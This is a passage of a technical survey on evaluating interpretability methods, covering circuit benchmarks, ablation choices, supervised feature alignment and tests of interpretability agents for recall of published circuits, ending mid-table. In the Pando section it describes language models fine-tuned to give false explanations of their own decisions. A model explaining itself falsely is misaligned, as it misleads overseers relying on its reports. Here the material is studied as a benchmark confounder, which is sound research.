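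| IOI circuit | Size | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 edges | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The model makes so few errors on IOI that dropping those prompts barely changes the overall figure. The human circuit agrees with the model on about 98.8% of all prompts and 99.5% of those the model answers correctly. The effect is much larger on harder tasks. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, Gemma-2 2B gets 237 of 586 test questions wrong. A circuit with 1% of the model's edges reproduced 80.3% of its right answers and 54.4% of its wrong ones, or about 70% of all its answers. Scoring only the questions the model answered correctly would raise that figure by more than 10 percentage points.

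Zhang and colleagues kept the model's errors in the discovery prompts for the three automatic methods in the table, and the methods' objective was to match the model's output distribution. So withholding the correct answers doesn't ensure that a circuit will reproduce the model's errors. The experiment doesn't show what happens when the discovery prompts exclude those errors.

The rarity of errors isn't the whole explanation, since they made up 38.4% of the discovery prompts for Gemma on ARC-Challenge. In a separate IOI experiment with ACDC, giving errors half the total weight raised agreement on them from 9.3% to 37.0% but lowered agreement on correct prompts from 98.7% to 91.0%.

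Another possibility is that errors are close calls, which any small change can flip. To test this, Zhang and colleagues paired errors with correct answers that the model had preferred by a similar margin. The human IOI circuit still reproduced 94.9% of the model's correct answers and only 14.8% of its errors. But on ARC-Challenge with Llama-3.1 8B, a larger model from Meta, a circuit with 2% of the edges reproduced 46.7% of the matched correct answers and 54.9% of the errors. Without matching, it had reproduced 80.0% of the correct answers. Close calls therefore explain little of the gap on IOI but can explain all of it on ARC-Challenge.

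The errors that IOI circuits miss have identifiable causes. Zhang and colleagues added heads to the human circuit, and the extended circuit reproduces 137 more errors. Replacing what the added heads read from the object word with information from "snack" restored the right name in 107 of those 137 cases. The object in the sentence can affect which name GPT-2 small picks, but a score based only on prompts the model answers correctly does little to reward a method for finding that influence.

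### Choosing the variable in advance

*MIB*'s causal-variable track also gives methods a hypothesis about what the network computes. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where", in which researchers write down an algorithm, then search the network for its variables. For two-digit addition, the algorithm adds the ones digits, sets a carry variable to 1 if the sum exceeds 9, and adds the carry to the tens digits.

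The test replaces the variable's value in one sum with its value from another. For 17 + 25, the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. For 30 + 47, the carry is 0. If the algorithm processes 17 + 25 but takes the carry from 30 + 47, it outputs 32. The researchers then run the network on 17 + 25, replace the features that supposedly hold the carry with their values from 30 + 47, and check whether the network also outputs 32. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these replacements for which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

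Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which features to swap. It looks for a few directions in the network's hidden vector and adjusts them by gradient descent to minimise

$$\text{CE}\big(\mathcal{H}_{X \leftarrow X(c)}(b),\ \mathcal{N}_{\Pi \leftarrow \Pi(c)}(b)\big),$$

where CE is the cross-entropy, a measure of mismatch. $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm, $\mathcal{N}$ is the network, $b$ is the original input and $c$ is the counterfactual one. $X$ is the variable, and $\Pi$ is the part of the hidden vector along the chosen directions. The algorithm's output after each swap thus serves as a training label.

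*MIB* compares DAS with three sets of features that don't depend on the hypothesis: single dimensions of the hidden vector (neurons), the directions in which activations vary most (PCA), and the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that represents the hidden vector using a few features from a very large set. But the benchmark still chooses which of these features to swap by training a mask on the same labels. Only the baseline that swaps the whole vector needs no labels.

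The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses. The tasks are ARC-Easy (the easier set of science questions), addition, and RAVEL (questions about facts such as which continent a city is on).

| Features | What the labels determine | Position of the answer (ARC-Easy, Llama) | Letter of the answer (ARC-Easy, Llama) | Carry (addition, Llama) | Continent (RAVEL, Gemma) |
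|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | Directions | 74 (84) | 88 (99) | 54 (65) | 75 (85) |
| Neurons | Selection | 69 (82) | 85 (100) | 47 (58) | 66 (71) |
| PCA | Selection | 72 (83) | 84 (100) | 37 (56) | 63 (70) |
| SAE | Selection | 55 (67) | 74 (94) | 38 (55) | 64 (72) |
| Whole vector | Nothing | 47 (72) | 68 (100) | 35 (45) | 48 (62) |

DAS has the best average in all four columns, but it uses the labels most. Its lead over the masked features shows how much it helps to build directions for a known variable instead of selecting them from an existing set. *MIB* therefore treats DAS as a "skyline" for unsupervised features. The comparison between SAE features and neurons is fairer, because both use the same kind of mask and the same labels. On these tasks, that comparison supports the benchmark's conclusion that SAE features are no better than neurons.

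The hypothesis in the addition task, the carry rule, isn't a leak, because anyone can write it down without having studied Llama and the test can reject it. But a high score would not mean that DAS had discovered the rule, since the researchers supplied it. The benchmark also sets the number of directions DAS uses in advance, at 16 for the carry and half the size of the hidden vector for the answer's letter.

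### Why a supervised match can be spurious

It is unsafe to infer from a close match after DAS training that the network implements the algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) points out that researchers who use DAS treat such a match as sufficient evidence. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a slightly more flexible map on the carry variable in Llama. The map rotates the hidden vector, as DAS does, then applies a linear transformation to two of the rotated coordinates. Swapping the carry had the intended effect far more often with this map than with a rotation alone.

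The map appears to have combined two unrelated directions. One separates sums with a carry from sums without one, and moving the hidden vector along the other raises or lowers the answer by ten. This lets the map use a difference in the carry to change the answer, even if the network never connects the two. When Sutter and colleagues removed both directions, Llama's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of directions left it at about 99.1%.

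That is strong evidence that Llama doesn't need these directions to add, although networks sometimes compensate for a missing part. Llama may still represent the carry nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues also trained a map for a rule that no competent English model should follow, in which sentences about a man take a singular verb and sentences about a woman take a plural verb. Swapping the supposed feature still shifted Pythia-1b, a small language model, towards the verb that fit the rule. The researchers also proved that an invertible linear map can always link two such directions if the inputs are far enough apart along one and the other reliably steers the output.

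This is a problem for the benchmark as well as for DAS. *MIB* accepts any invertible map as a submission and predicts that beating its baselines "will require genuine progress". The carry map is invertible, and a submission like it could beat the baselines with a variable the network doesn't use.

The choice of counterfactual prompts can also create a false match. DAS seemed to find the carry in Llama's middle layers when tested on pairs of sums that differed only in the carry, but it failed on randomly chosen sums. The benchmark's paper suggests that DAS had instead found the tens digit of the answer, which changed whenever the carry did in the first set of pairs.

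### Heads and positions from earlier work

One can form a hypothesis about arithmetic without knowing anything about the network, but the IOI baselines in the same track rely on a published circuit. They use only four heads in GPT-2 small, which Wang and colleagues identified as steering the model away from the repeated name. The model has 144 heads, so there are about 17 million possible sets of four. A user studying a new model would have to find the right heads first.

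The expected outputs also come from these heads. Wang and colleagues had found that the heads carry information about both the position and the identity of the repeated name. The authors of *MIB* repeated the experiment on their own prompts. They intervened on the four heads and fitted a formula for the logit difference,

$$0.048 + 2.005\,P + 0.768\,T,$$

where $P$ is 1 if the intervention leaves the position information unchanged and −1 if it reverses it, and $T$ does the same for the name's identity. The baselines then try to separate the two kinds of information within the same heads, and their score is the mean squared error between the formula's prediction and the model's output.

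DAS had an error of 2.20 for position and 2.08 for identity, compared with 2.45 and 2.82 for the best assignment of whole heads. These errors are large, because reversing the name's identity changes the predicted logit difference by about 1.5, and the typical error of DAS is about 1.4 (the square root of 2.08). Some of this error is unavoidable because the formula ignores differences between prompts. The result supports the claim that DAS separates two signals within known heads somewhat better than whole-head swaps do, but it provides no evidence that DAS can find the heads.

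For the other tasks, the benchmark tested a few hand-picked token positions in every layer. For addition prompts, these were the last token and the end of the second number; for RAVEL prompts, they were the last token and the end of the city's name. A user could make the same choices from the wording of the prompts, so these choices involve no oracle information. The multiple-choice tasks are less clear-cut because one of the positions is the letter of the correct answer, and locating it requires knowing the answer. The filter makes this mostly harmless, since the model's own answer is correct on every remaining prompt.

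Reporting the best layer doesn't require a reference either, because a user with the same hypothesis could compute the same accuracy. To avoid selecting noise, they should choose the layer on one set of prompts and report its score on another. The best layer's score can also be trivial. In the table, swapping the whole vector finds the answer's letter with 100% accuracy in the best layer, but swapping it at the last token of the final layer guarantees this, because the model produces its answer there. The whole vector's average across layers is only 68%.

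### Using the evaluator's ablation

In its circuit track, *MIB* finds circuits with several kinds of ablation but always tests their faithfulness with counterfactual inputs. EAP can ablate with the same counterfactual values, with average activations, or with constants optimised to do as little damage as possible. The table shows how the choice of ablation affects CMD on GPT-2 small and AUROC on a small IOI model with a trained-in circuit.

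| Method and replacement values | CMD, GPT-2 small (lower is better) | AUROC, known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP, counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| EAP, average | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| EAP, optimised constants | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| Exact edge patching, counterfactual | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.44 |

EAP with counterfactual values had a better CMD than EAP with averages in all 11 combinations of task and model, though the difference was sometimes small. On GPT-2 small, it kept this advantage on the new prompts in the benchmark's private test set (a CMD of 0.03, against 0.27 with averages), because the test still uses the same kind of ablation. On the model with a known circuit, however, EAP with averages did better.

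The benchmark paper gives two explanations for the better CMD. Discovery with counterfactual values more closely resembles the test, and it picks out the intended difference between the two prompts more precisely. If the second explanation were the main one, we might expect counterfactual values to help recover the known circuit too, but they didn't. AUROC compares edges with a reference and involves no ablation at test time, so matching the test can't improve AUROC. The reversal suggests some of the CMD advantage comes from matching the test. But this is weak evidence, because the AUROC difference is only 0.05 on one small model, and the comparison changes the model as well as the measure.

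The contrast is even greater for exact edge patching, which has the best CMD on GPT-2 small but ranks the edges of the known circuit worse than random scores do, with an AUROC of 0.28. It also did poorly on IOI in Qwen-2.5, with a CMD of 0.49. The paper notes that the method was run on fewer examples because it is slow, and that measuring each edge separately may not predict the effect of removing many edges together. Having fewer examples would mainly add noise and push AUROC towards 0.5, so it doesn't readily explain the 0.28. Measuring edges separately might explain it, because two true edges that can replace each other would both look unimportant.

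Zhang and colleagues compare ablations more directly by testing the same IOI circuits under different ones. Wang and colleagues had validated the human circuit using average values, whereas Zhang and colleagues chose the size of the Edge Pruning circuit using counterfactual values. The table gives normalised faithfulness, where 1 means that the circuit matches the model's average score.

| Circuit | Tested with averages | Tested with counterfactual values |
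|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.956 | 0.644 |
| Edge Pruning | 1.486 | 1.002 |
| EAP-IG | 0.987 | 0.905 |

The human circuit matches the model more closely than the Edge Pruning circuit under one ablation and less closely under the other. Each circuit looks better under the ablation that researchers used to choose or validate it. EAP-IG is an exception, because it does slightly better with averages even though its size also came from a test with counterfactual values.

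### How the ablation changes the best circuit

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two used the same ablation procedure. Among other differences, the studies varied in what values they replaced ablated activations with, whether they ablated nodes or edges, and whether they treated each word position separately.

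These choices had large effects on the human IOI circuit. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised its faithfulness substantially, while ablating at every word position lowered it. The version closest to the circuit Wang and colleagues described, with specific edges at specific positions, recovered well over 100% of the model's logit difference at the median. Miller and colleagues argue that Wang and colleagues might have included different edges if they had seen these results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found a similar effect on a copying task, where keeping all outgoing edges of the selected components raised circuit accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected edges.

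Even in a compiled model, which circuit is correct can depend on the type of ablation. In the Tracr model that computes the running fraction of x's, one edge from the input to an attention head carries only information about word positions. Positions are the same in every prompt, so replacing the edge's value with one from another prompt changes nothing that the model uses. Replacing it with zero removes the position information. The edge therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under counterfactual ablation.

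Conmy and colleagues had included such edges in their reference circuits, but the methods they tested used or approximated counterfactual ablation. When Miller and colleagues redefined the references to match that ablation, ACDC, SP and HISP all recovered both Tracr circuits perfectly. ACDC already worked with edges, but Miller and colleagues had also adapted SP and HISP to score edges instead of nodes, so the new references may not explain all of the improvement for those two.

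Conmy and colleagues got their perfect match under zero ablation by changing the method instead of the reference. Either change makes the score fairer, because the method's output is then compared with a reference for the same question. But the score isn't fairer if a researcher chooses the ablation by how well it recovers the reference.

Users have no reference, but they can choose an ablation by deciding what they want explained. Miller and colleagues write that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology." They recommend zero ablation for someone who wants the IOI circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all. Mean ablation suits someone who takes that mechanism for granted and wants to know how the model picks the right name.

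## Testing language-model agents on circuits already published

Researchers now use language-model agents for some interpretability work. The agent proposes an experiment, runs it with software tools, and uses the result to choose the next one. Researchers often test an agent on a circuit that people have already explained, and count how often it reaches the same explanation. But the published explanation may be in the language model's training data, in which case the agent can repeat it without learning anything from its experiments. There is direct evidence of this leak for the IOI circuit, and weaker evidence that agents make informed guesses about other circuits.

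### Six published circuits

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* describes an agent that runs on Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025. For each task, the agent gets 20 prompts and a list of the components in the published circuit, and it studies one component at a time. In each round it interprets the latest results, writes several hypotheses and requests new experiments, often on prompts it writes itself. It can look at an attention head's pattern, replace a component's activation with its value on another prompt, or use the logit lens, which shows which words a component's output makes more likely. Once the agent has described every component, Claude groups them by function.

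The comparison system has to explain the component in a single pass. It receives the results of the same tools on ten of the prompts, with randomly chosen counterfactual prompts for the replacements, and cannot request anything more.

The table lists the six tasks. The last column shows the share of components in the largest published group, which is the score an agent would get by giving every component that group's description.

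| Task | Model | Components | Groups | Largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 18 | 6 | 22% |
| IOI | Pythia-160M | 14 | 7 | 29% |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | 12 | 2 | 67% |
| Acronyms ("Chief Executive Officer" → "CEO") | GPT-2 small | 8 | 3 | 50% |
| Colour of a named object | GPT-2 medium | 27 | 3 | 41% |
| Entity tracking (which object is in which box) | LLaMA-7B | 64 | 4 | 63% |

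Another language model, GPT-5, acts as the judge. It reads an explanation of one component, along with the published descriptions of all the groups in that circuit, and picks the group whose description is closest. The explanation counts as correct if the component belongs to that group. A second score applies the same test to the agent's descriptions of its own groups. A third score, which needs no judge, is the share of components on which the agent's groups and the published groups agree, after the groups are paired to make that share as large as possible.

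Both systems came fairly close to the human explanations, though neither matched them consistently. The agent made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 per component, and did about as well as the single pass. Some of its experiments were sensible, such as checking whether a head that copies the recipient's name also works when the recipient is a company. But the scores depend only on the final descriptions, so ruling out a wrong explanation along the way earns no credit.

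The scores also need a better baseline than zero. The published grouping of the Greater-Than circuit puts the eight attention heads in one group and the four MLPs in the other, so sorting the components by type reproduces it exactly without running the model.

Some disagreements with published descriptions count against the agent even though those descriptions are doubtful. Earlier researchers had described one head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous word, but on 150 ordinary text samples, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The largest group in the entity-tracking circuit contains 40 heads that supposedly fetch the object in the box the prompt asks about. Only 12 of them attended most strongly to the correct object in more than half of 500 examples.

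### What Claude knew before the experiments

To test for memorisation, the researchers asked Claude to list the heads in the IOI circuit and their functions, without experiments or web access. The published response puts 16 of the 18 heads in the correct groups. It omits the two heads that work against the correct name and lists two wrong heads among those that detect repeated names. If we score this list like the agent's explanations, it gets 89%, so experiments could add at most 11 percentage points.

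None of this was obvious from the agent's work. Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task, most of its explanations avoided the original paper's terms, and its final answers contained errors. However, one single-pass explanation used the published term "name mover" for a head. So a benchmark designer can't rule out recall just because an agent's transcript looks like original work.

The judge, GPT-5, also recalled parts of the IOI circuit, though less accurately than Claude. If an explanation includes the head's index, GPT-5 could match the head to the right group from memory, even when the description is vague. Removing the index before judging would prevent this.

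Claude didn't recognise the entity-tracking circuit and couldn't name its heads. It still guessed an algorithm much like the published one: link each object to its box, find the box in the question, then retrieve the object. It wrongly placed retrieval in layers 8 to 11, when the published retrieval heads are in layers 14 to 29. But the benchmark supplies the locations, so the agent only has to match a plausible sequence of steps to an ordered list of layers. If it labelled every head from layer 14 onwards an object fetcher and every earlier head a detector of the correct box's position, it would be right for 54 of the 64 heads. That boundary comes from the published answer, but an agent that expects retrieval to happen late could guess a layer close to it.

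The researchers then tried to separate recall from reasoning by corrupting the experimental results for IOI. They shuffled each result and mixed it with the original:

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original} + \alpha\cdot\text{shuffled}.$$

Both systems' scores changed little up to $\alpha = 0.7$ and fell substantially above it. The fall shows that the experimental results influenced the explanations, so memory alone can't explain the scores. However, the agent was instructed to base its conclusions only on experimental results. It may therefore have followed misleading results over a correct memory, while still relying on memory when the two agreed.

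The stable scores at lower noise are also ambiguous. Suppose a head gives 0.87 of its attention to the recipient's name. At $\alpha = 0.7$, the original result contributes 0.26 to that name, while the shuffled copy puts 0.61 on a random word. In a single prompt, the random word looks more important. But if the shuffle differs between prompts, only the recipient gets attention consistently, and a careful reader could find the pattern by comparing prompts. Adding the same noise to an unpublished circuit of similar difficulty would be more informative, since an agent that cannot recall the circuit should lose accuracy sooner.

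### Scoring the groups without a published answer

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* also proposes a score that doesn't use the human explanations. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. The researchers swap the weights that determine where a head attends (KQ), and separately those that determine what it writes (OV). They measure each change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), a symmetric measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

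$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{JSD_{KQ}} + \sqrt{JSD_{OV}}\right).$$

They then compute a silhouette score. For each head, let $a$ be its average distance to the other heads in its group and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other group. The head's score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, which is positive when the head is closer to its own group.

| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | Single pass, average |
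|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Object colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The score separates random groupings from published ones on every task. It also tends to be higher for groupings that more closely match the published one, with rank correlations from 0.32 to 0.74 on four tasks but only 0.03 for IOI in Pythia. A researcher could therefore use it to choose among several runs on a circuit that nobody has explained.

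The score doesn't detect recall, though. An agent that recites the published IOI groups gets 0.21, the same as the humans who found them. The score also covers only attention heads, and it tests whether heads belong together but not whether the description of their function is right. The researchers call it a proof of concept.

### Explaining circuits built for the purpose

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) reduce the risk of recall by using less familiar circuits. Their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, contains 84 circuits from InterpBench, whose small transformers follow known programs. They left out the IOI tasks because an agent might remember them. They labelled each of the 163 components with one of five roles and a short description. For instance, in the model that computes the running fraction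 of x's, the MLP is an "indicator" and the attention head is an "aggregator".

The agent, HYVE, receives the circuit's components and some examples of the model's inputs and outputs. For each component, it observes the activations, proposes a function, and writes code to test the proposal by intervening on the model. If the test refutes the proposal, HYVE makes another, up to three in total. It sees the list of five roles only after it has finished investigating.

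Khan and colleagues ran HYVE with four language models. Two of them, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also judged the descriptions. Only the lower of their scores counted, which limits how much a model can gain by favouring its own work. Human raters scored how well the planned tests addressed the proposals for 17 components.

| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3 Coder 30B |
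|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of component description (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct description of the whole task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
| Soundness of planned tests (0 to 2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

The three stronger models nearly always based their proposals on what they had observed, and most of the problems arose in later steps. Some planned tests checked only part of a proposal. In one case, an agent proposed that an MLP detected spam by combining information from earlier words, then planned a test that didn't check whether the MLP combined anything. Other tests failed because the code mixed up array dimensions or miscounted word positions. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but barely half of its code ran. HYVE also ran out of attempts on some components and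 kept its last, unsupported proposal as the answer.

The role scores look less impressive when compared with guessing from component type. The benchmark has 43 attention components and 120 MLPs. Aggregators and routers together also number 43, and components with the other three roles number 120, which suggests that component type largely determines the possible roles. If so, calling every attention component an aggregator and every MLP a "mapper" would be right for 104 of the 163 components, or 64%, only slightly below Qwen's 67%.

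An agent can also work out the whole task from the examples. Khan and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, the same materials on 31 tasks without HYVE's fixed procedure. Claude Code described the task correctly as often as HYVE did, about 77% of the time, but did worse on the components' roles and descriptions. It intervened on the model in only 15 cases, and in four cases it never loaded the model. A correct task description is therefore poor evidence that an agent understood the circuit.

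Because HYVE starts with the correct components, its scores measure explanation but not discovery. An agent that had to find the components first could miss some, include irrelevant ones, or explain the wrong part of the network well.

Khan and colleagues also tested the agents on a circuit in Llama-3 8B that adds three numbers. The paper that identified this circuit shares an author with theirs and appeared after the reported training cutoffs of the three stronger models. Human raters judged Claude correct on eight of the ten components and partly correct on the other two. GPT-5.4 got six right and three partly right, while Gemini got one right and two partly right. Gemini often assumed that a component caused the answer because the logit lens showed the answer in that component's output. Ten components are too few to rank the models, but Gemini's result shows that a high score on small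 synthetic circuits may not carry over to models like Llama-3 8B.

### Fresh rules in 720 models

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, go further and plant a new rule in every model. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2 2B to answer yes or no to a description with ten fields, such as the details of a car for sale. Each copy follows a randomly sampled decision tree that uses one to four of the fields. No paper describes these rules, and common sense about cars is little help in guessing them because the answers at the ends of the branches are also random.

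An agent can't recall a fresh rule, but it might still learn the rule by asking the model. If the agent also has an interpretability tool, the tool may get credit for information that came from the model's replies. Zhong and colleagues call this the "elicitation confounder" and control for it by training a third of the models to explain their answers truthfully, a third to give only answers, and a third to cite a false rule based on irrelevant fields.

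Every method gets the same ten inputs with the model's answers, plus at most one extra source of information. GPT-5.1 infers a rule from these, and GPT-4.1 applies it to 90 further inputs. The table shows how often the predictions match the model's answers.

| Extra information | No explanation | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
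| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching (RelP) | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the model explains itself truthfully, asking it works better than any of the internal tools. When it gives no explanation or a false one, the two gradient-based methods, plain gradients and RelP, improve on the ten examples alone by about 3 to 5 percentage points. Without this control, a benchmark of truthful models could make a tool look useful when a question would have been enough, and a benchmark of deceptive models would make asking look less useful than it is.

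Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what a tool can add. Let $D$ be the ten examples, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new input and $Y$ the model's answer to it. For the best possible predictor, the gain in accuracy from $W$ is at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)},$$

where $I$ is the information that $W$ adds about $Y$ once everything else is known. A tool that adds no information can't help such a predictor. Real language models are not perfect predictors, however, so a tool could help them just by making a pattern in the examples easier to notice.

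One of *Pando*'s baselines shows how well a method can score without using the model's internals. It takes a vote among sampled decision trees that fit the ten examples. It scores 77.1% with no explanation and 78.5% with a false one, compared with RelP's 78.7% in the second case. This baseline also uses oracle information, because it assumes correctly that the rule is a decision tree. But RelP is clearly better at identifying which fields the rule uses. With no explanation, its F1 is 0.78, against 0.68 for the vote and 0.62 for the examples alone. This difference is better evidence than the gain in accuracy that RelP extracts something from the model's internals.

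*Pando* uses a rule about inputs as its reference, so it doesn't test whether a method finds the right heads or edges. Its input fields are also neatly labelled, which suits methods that score pieces of the input.

### Unpublished circuits, new labels and no access

Planted rules and newly analysed circuits protect against recall only until a language model trains on them. A circuit published after one model's training cutoff may be in the next model's training data, so the Llama addition test would need to be rechecked for each new agent. The appendix of *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* lists the heads and functions of all six circuits. Keeping test circuits private protects against recall for longer, but it doesn't stop an agent from guessing a function from the prompts.

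Cutting off internet access does not rule out leakage either. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) ask agents to find the sparse-autoencoder feature that best represents a concept, such as Portuguese text, among 131,072 candidates. They disable network access and hide the expert's choice, but that choice comes from Neuronpedia, a public website, so an agent could have learned it in training. An error in the expert's choice would affect the scoring less, because a different feature can also score well. Scores depend on how strongly and selectively a feature responds to the concept and whether amplifying it changes the model's output. The best agent averaged 65.8, compared with 85.6 for the expert features.

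Changing the labels can show that an agent is relying on memory. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the raw weights of small image classifiers as text, without tools. Claude recognised networks trained on CIFAR-10. Ahmed then renumbered one network's outputs so that the four vehicle classes moved to new positions. Claude still grouped those four outputs together, but it named them by the standard CIFAR-10 order, and all nine pairs of classes it interpreted were wrong. For example, it mistook automobile and truck for deer and horse. This was a single run, but the errors are hard to explain without memory, since the renumbering left the network's accuracy unchanged. Ahmed also scrambled the weights, which is a weaker test because it destroys the structure an agent would need to interpret the network without memory.

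A benchmark designer can renumber the heads within a transformer layer in the same way, because the layer adds up their outputs and their order doesn't matter. This would hide very little in the IOI circuit, because the layer number alone determines the published group of every head in the test except the two in layer 10, out of 18 in total. The designer would also have to hide which layer each head is in, and the agent might still recognise the task from the sentences about Mary and John.

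A no-access control accounts for both recall and guessing. The agent gets the same prompts, list of components and answer format, but it can't run the model or see any experimental results. The same judge scores its answers, and the difference from the normal score estimates how much the experiments contributed. The agent must give an answer for every component. When the researchers asked Claude about entity tracking, they told it to admit ignorance instead of speculating. That is sensible when testing for recall, but it would make this control underestimate how well Claude can guess.

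A small difference may mean either that the agent is poor at experiments or that it already knew the answer, as Claude largely did for IOI. In the second case, the designer should replace the circuit, because it can't show whether the agent would succeed on an unfamiliar model. A large difference is more informative, though part of it can come from knowledge that the agent recalled only after an experiment reminded it.

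Work on agents that replicate research in other fields offers some checks that take less work. *ReproBAIT* (2026) had agents rebuild AI tools for biology from either a full paper or only its abstract. A language model then searched the transcripts for details that the agents hadn't been given. It found clear signs of recall in 7 of 72 attempts and possible signs in 17 more. A single tool accounted for 17 of these 24 attempts, so designers should check each circuit separately. However, such a search would miss recall that the agent doesn't mention, like Claude's on IOI. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) asked agents to identify papers from anonymised code and data, which they could rarely do. It also found no difference in performance between papers from before and after the training cutoff. That comparison can detect recall even if the agent never reveals it,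 but it needs many similar tasks on both sides of the cutoff, and there are still few published circuits.

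## Measuring how much the oracle information raises the score

To measure an oracle gap, researchers have to run the same method with and without a piece of oracle information and change nothing else. This takes little extra compute for most circuit benchmarks, because a method that ranks edges only has to produce its ranking once. But no published study seems to have run a circuit benchmark with and without the true size, or with and without a cutoff tuned on the reference. The worked example below therefore uses invented numbers, and the real evidence about circuits is indirect.

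### Four ways to set the cutoff

Start by saving each method's edge scores for every task. Then turn the same scores into circuits in four ways:

1. Keep as many edges as the reference circuit has.
2. Keep the number of edges that scores best against the reference.
3. Keep the number that scores best, on average, against the references for the other tasks.
4. Keep the number that the method's own rule selects without any reference.

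The first two use oracle information. A user could do the third, because other people have published circuits for other tasks, but it only works well if the new circuit is about as large as the old ones. If the models differ in size, it makes more sense to carry over a share of the edges or a score threshold. The fourth is the baseline. For method $m$ on task $t$, the gap is

$$G_{m,t} = S_{m,t}^{\text{with}} - S_{m,t}^{\text{without}}.$$

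In methods such as ACDC and L2X, the size setting affects the run itself, so the scores can't be frozen. One has to repeat the whole run with the same prompts and random seeds, and average over several seeds so that noise isn't mistaken for a gap. The same applies to leaks that affect the scores themselves, such as the true label or the evaluator's ablation.

The fourth condition also needs a plan for failures. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, a rule that set the circuit size from a measure of quality found no acceptable circuit for 52.3% of the 15,840 combinations of settings. The failure rate was 0.3% under one measure and 77.9% under another. Dropping these cases would leave only the easier ones in the baseline and probably make the gap look too small. It is better to decide in advance either to count a failure as an empty circuit or to have the method use a default size.

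### An invented example with two methods

Suppose methods A and B each rank the edges of five models, and the benchmark allows circuits of 10, 20, 40 or 80 edges. Zhang and colleagues recommend fixing such a list of sizes before the final evaluation. The numbers in this example are made up. The table shows how many true edges are in each method's top 10, 20, 40 and 80, and which size the method would choose by itself.

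| Task | True size | A: true edges in top 10 / 20 / 40 / 80 | B: true edges in top 10 / 20 / 40 / 80 | A's own size | B's own size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 / 9 / 10 / 10 | 6 / 8 / 9 / 10 | 40 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 / 16 / 19 / 20 | 8 / 14 / 17 / 19 | 80 | 20 |
| 3 | 20 | 10 / 13 / 17 / 19 | 7 / 11 / 17 / 19 | 40 | 40 |
| 4 | 40 | 10 / 19 / 32 / 38 | 9 / 17 / 30 / 37 | 10 | 40 |
| 5 | 40 | 10 / 18 / 30 / 36 | 8 / 15 / 26 / 35 | 80 | 20 |

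A has at least as many true edges as B at every size, so it ranks edges better. But the sizes A chooses are mostly far off, while B chooses the right size on three tasks and is off by a factor of two on the others.

We compute each score as $F1 = 2\,TP/(k+K)$, where $k$ is the number of edges kept and $K$ is the true size. On task 1, A gets $2 \times 8/(10+10) = 0.80$ at the true size, but $2 \times 10/(40+10) = 0.40$ at its own size of 40. To set A's cutoff for task 1 from the other tasks, we average its F1 on tasks 2 to 5 at each size. The average is highest at 40 edges (0.69, compared with 0.67 at 20 and less at 10 and 80), so A keeps 40 edges and again gets 0.40. The next table gives every result as A / B.

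| Task | True size | Tuned on the reference | Set on other tasks | No reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 / 0.60 | 0.80 / 0.60 | 0.40 / 0.36 | 0.40 / 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.80 / 0.70 | 0.80 / 0.70 | 0.63 / 0.57 | 0.40 / 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.65 / 0.55 | 0.67 / 0.57 | 0.65 / 0.57 | 0.57 / 0.57 |
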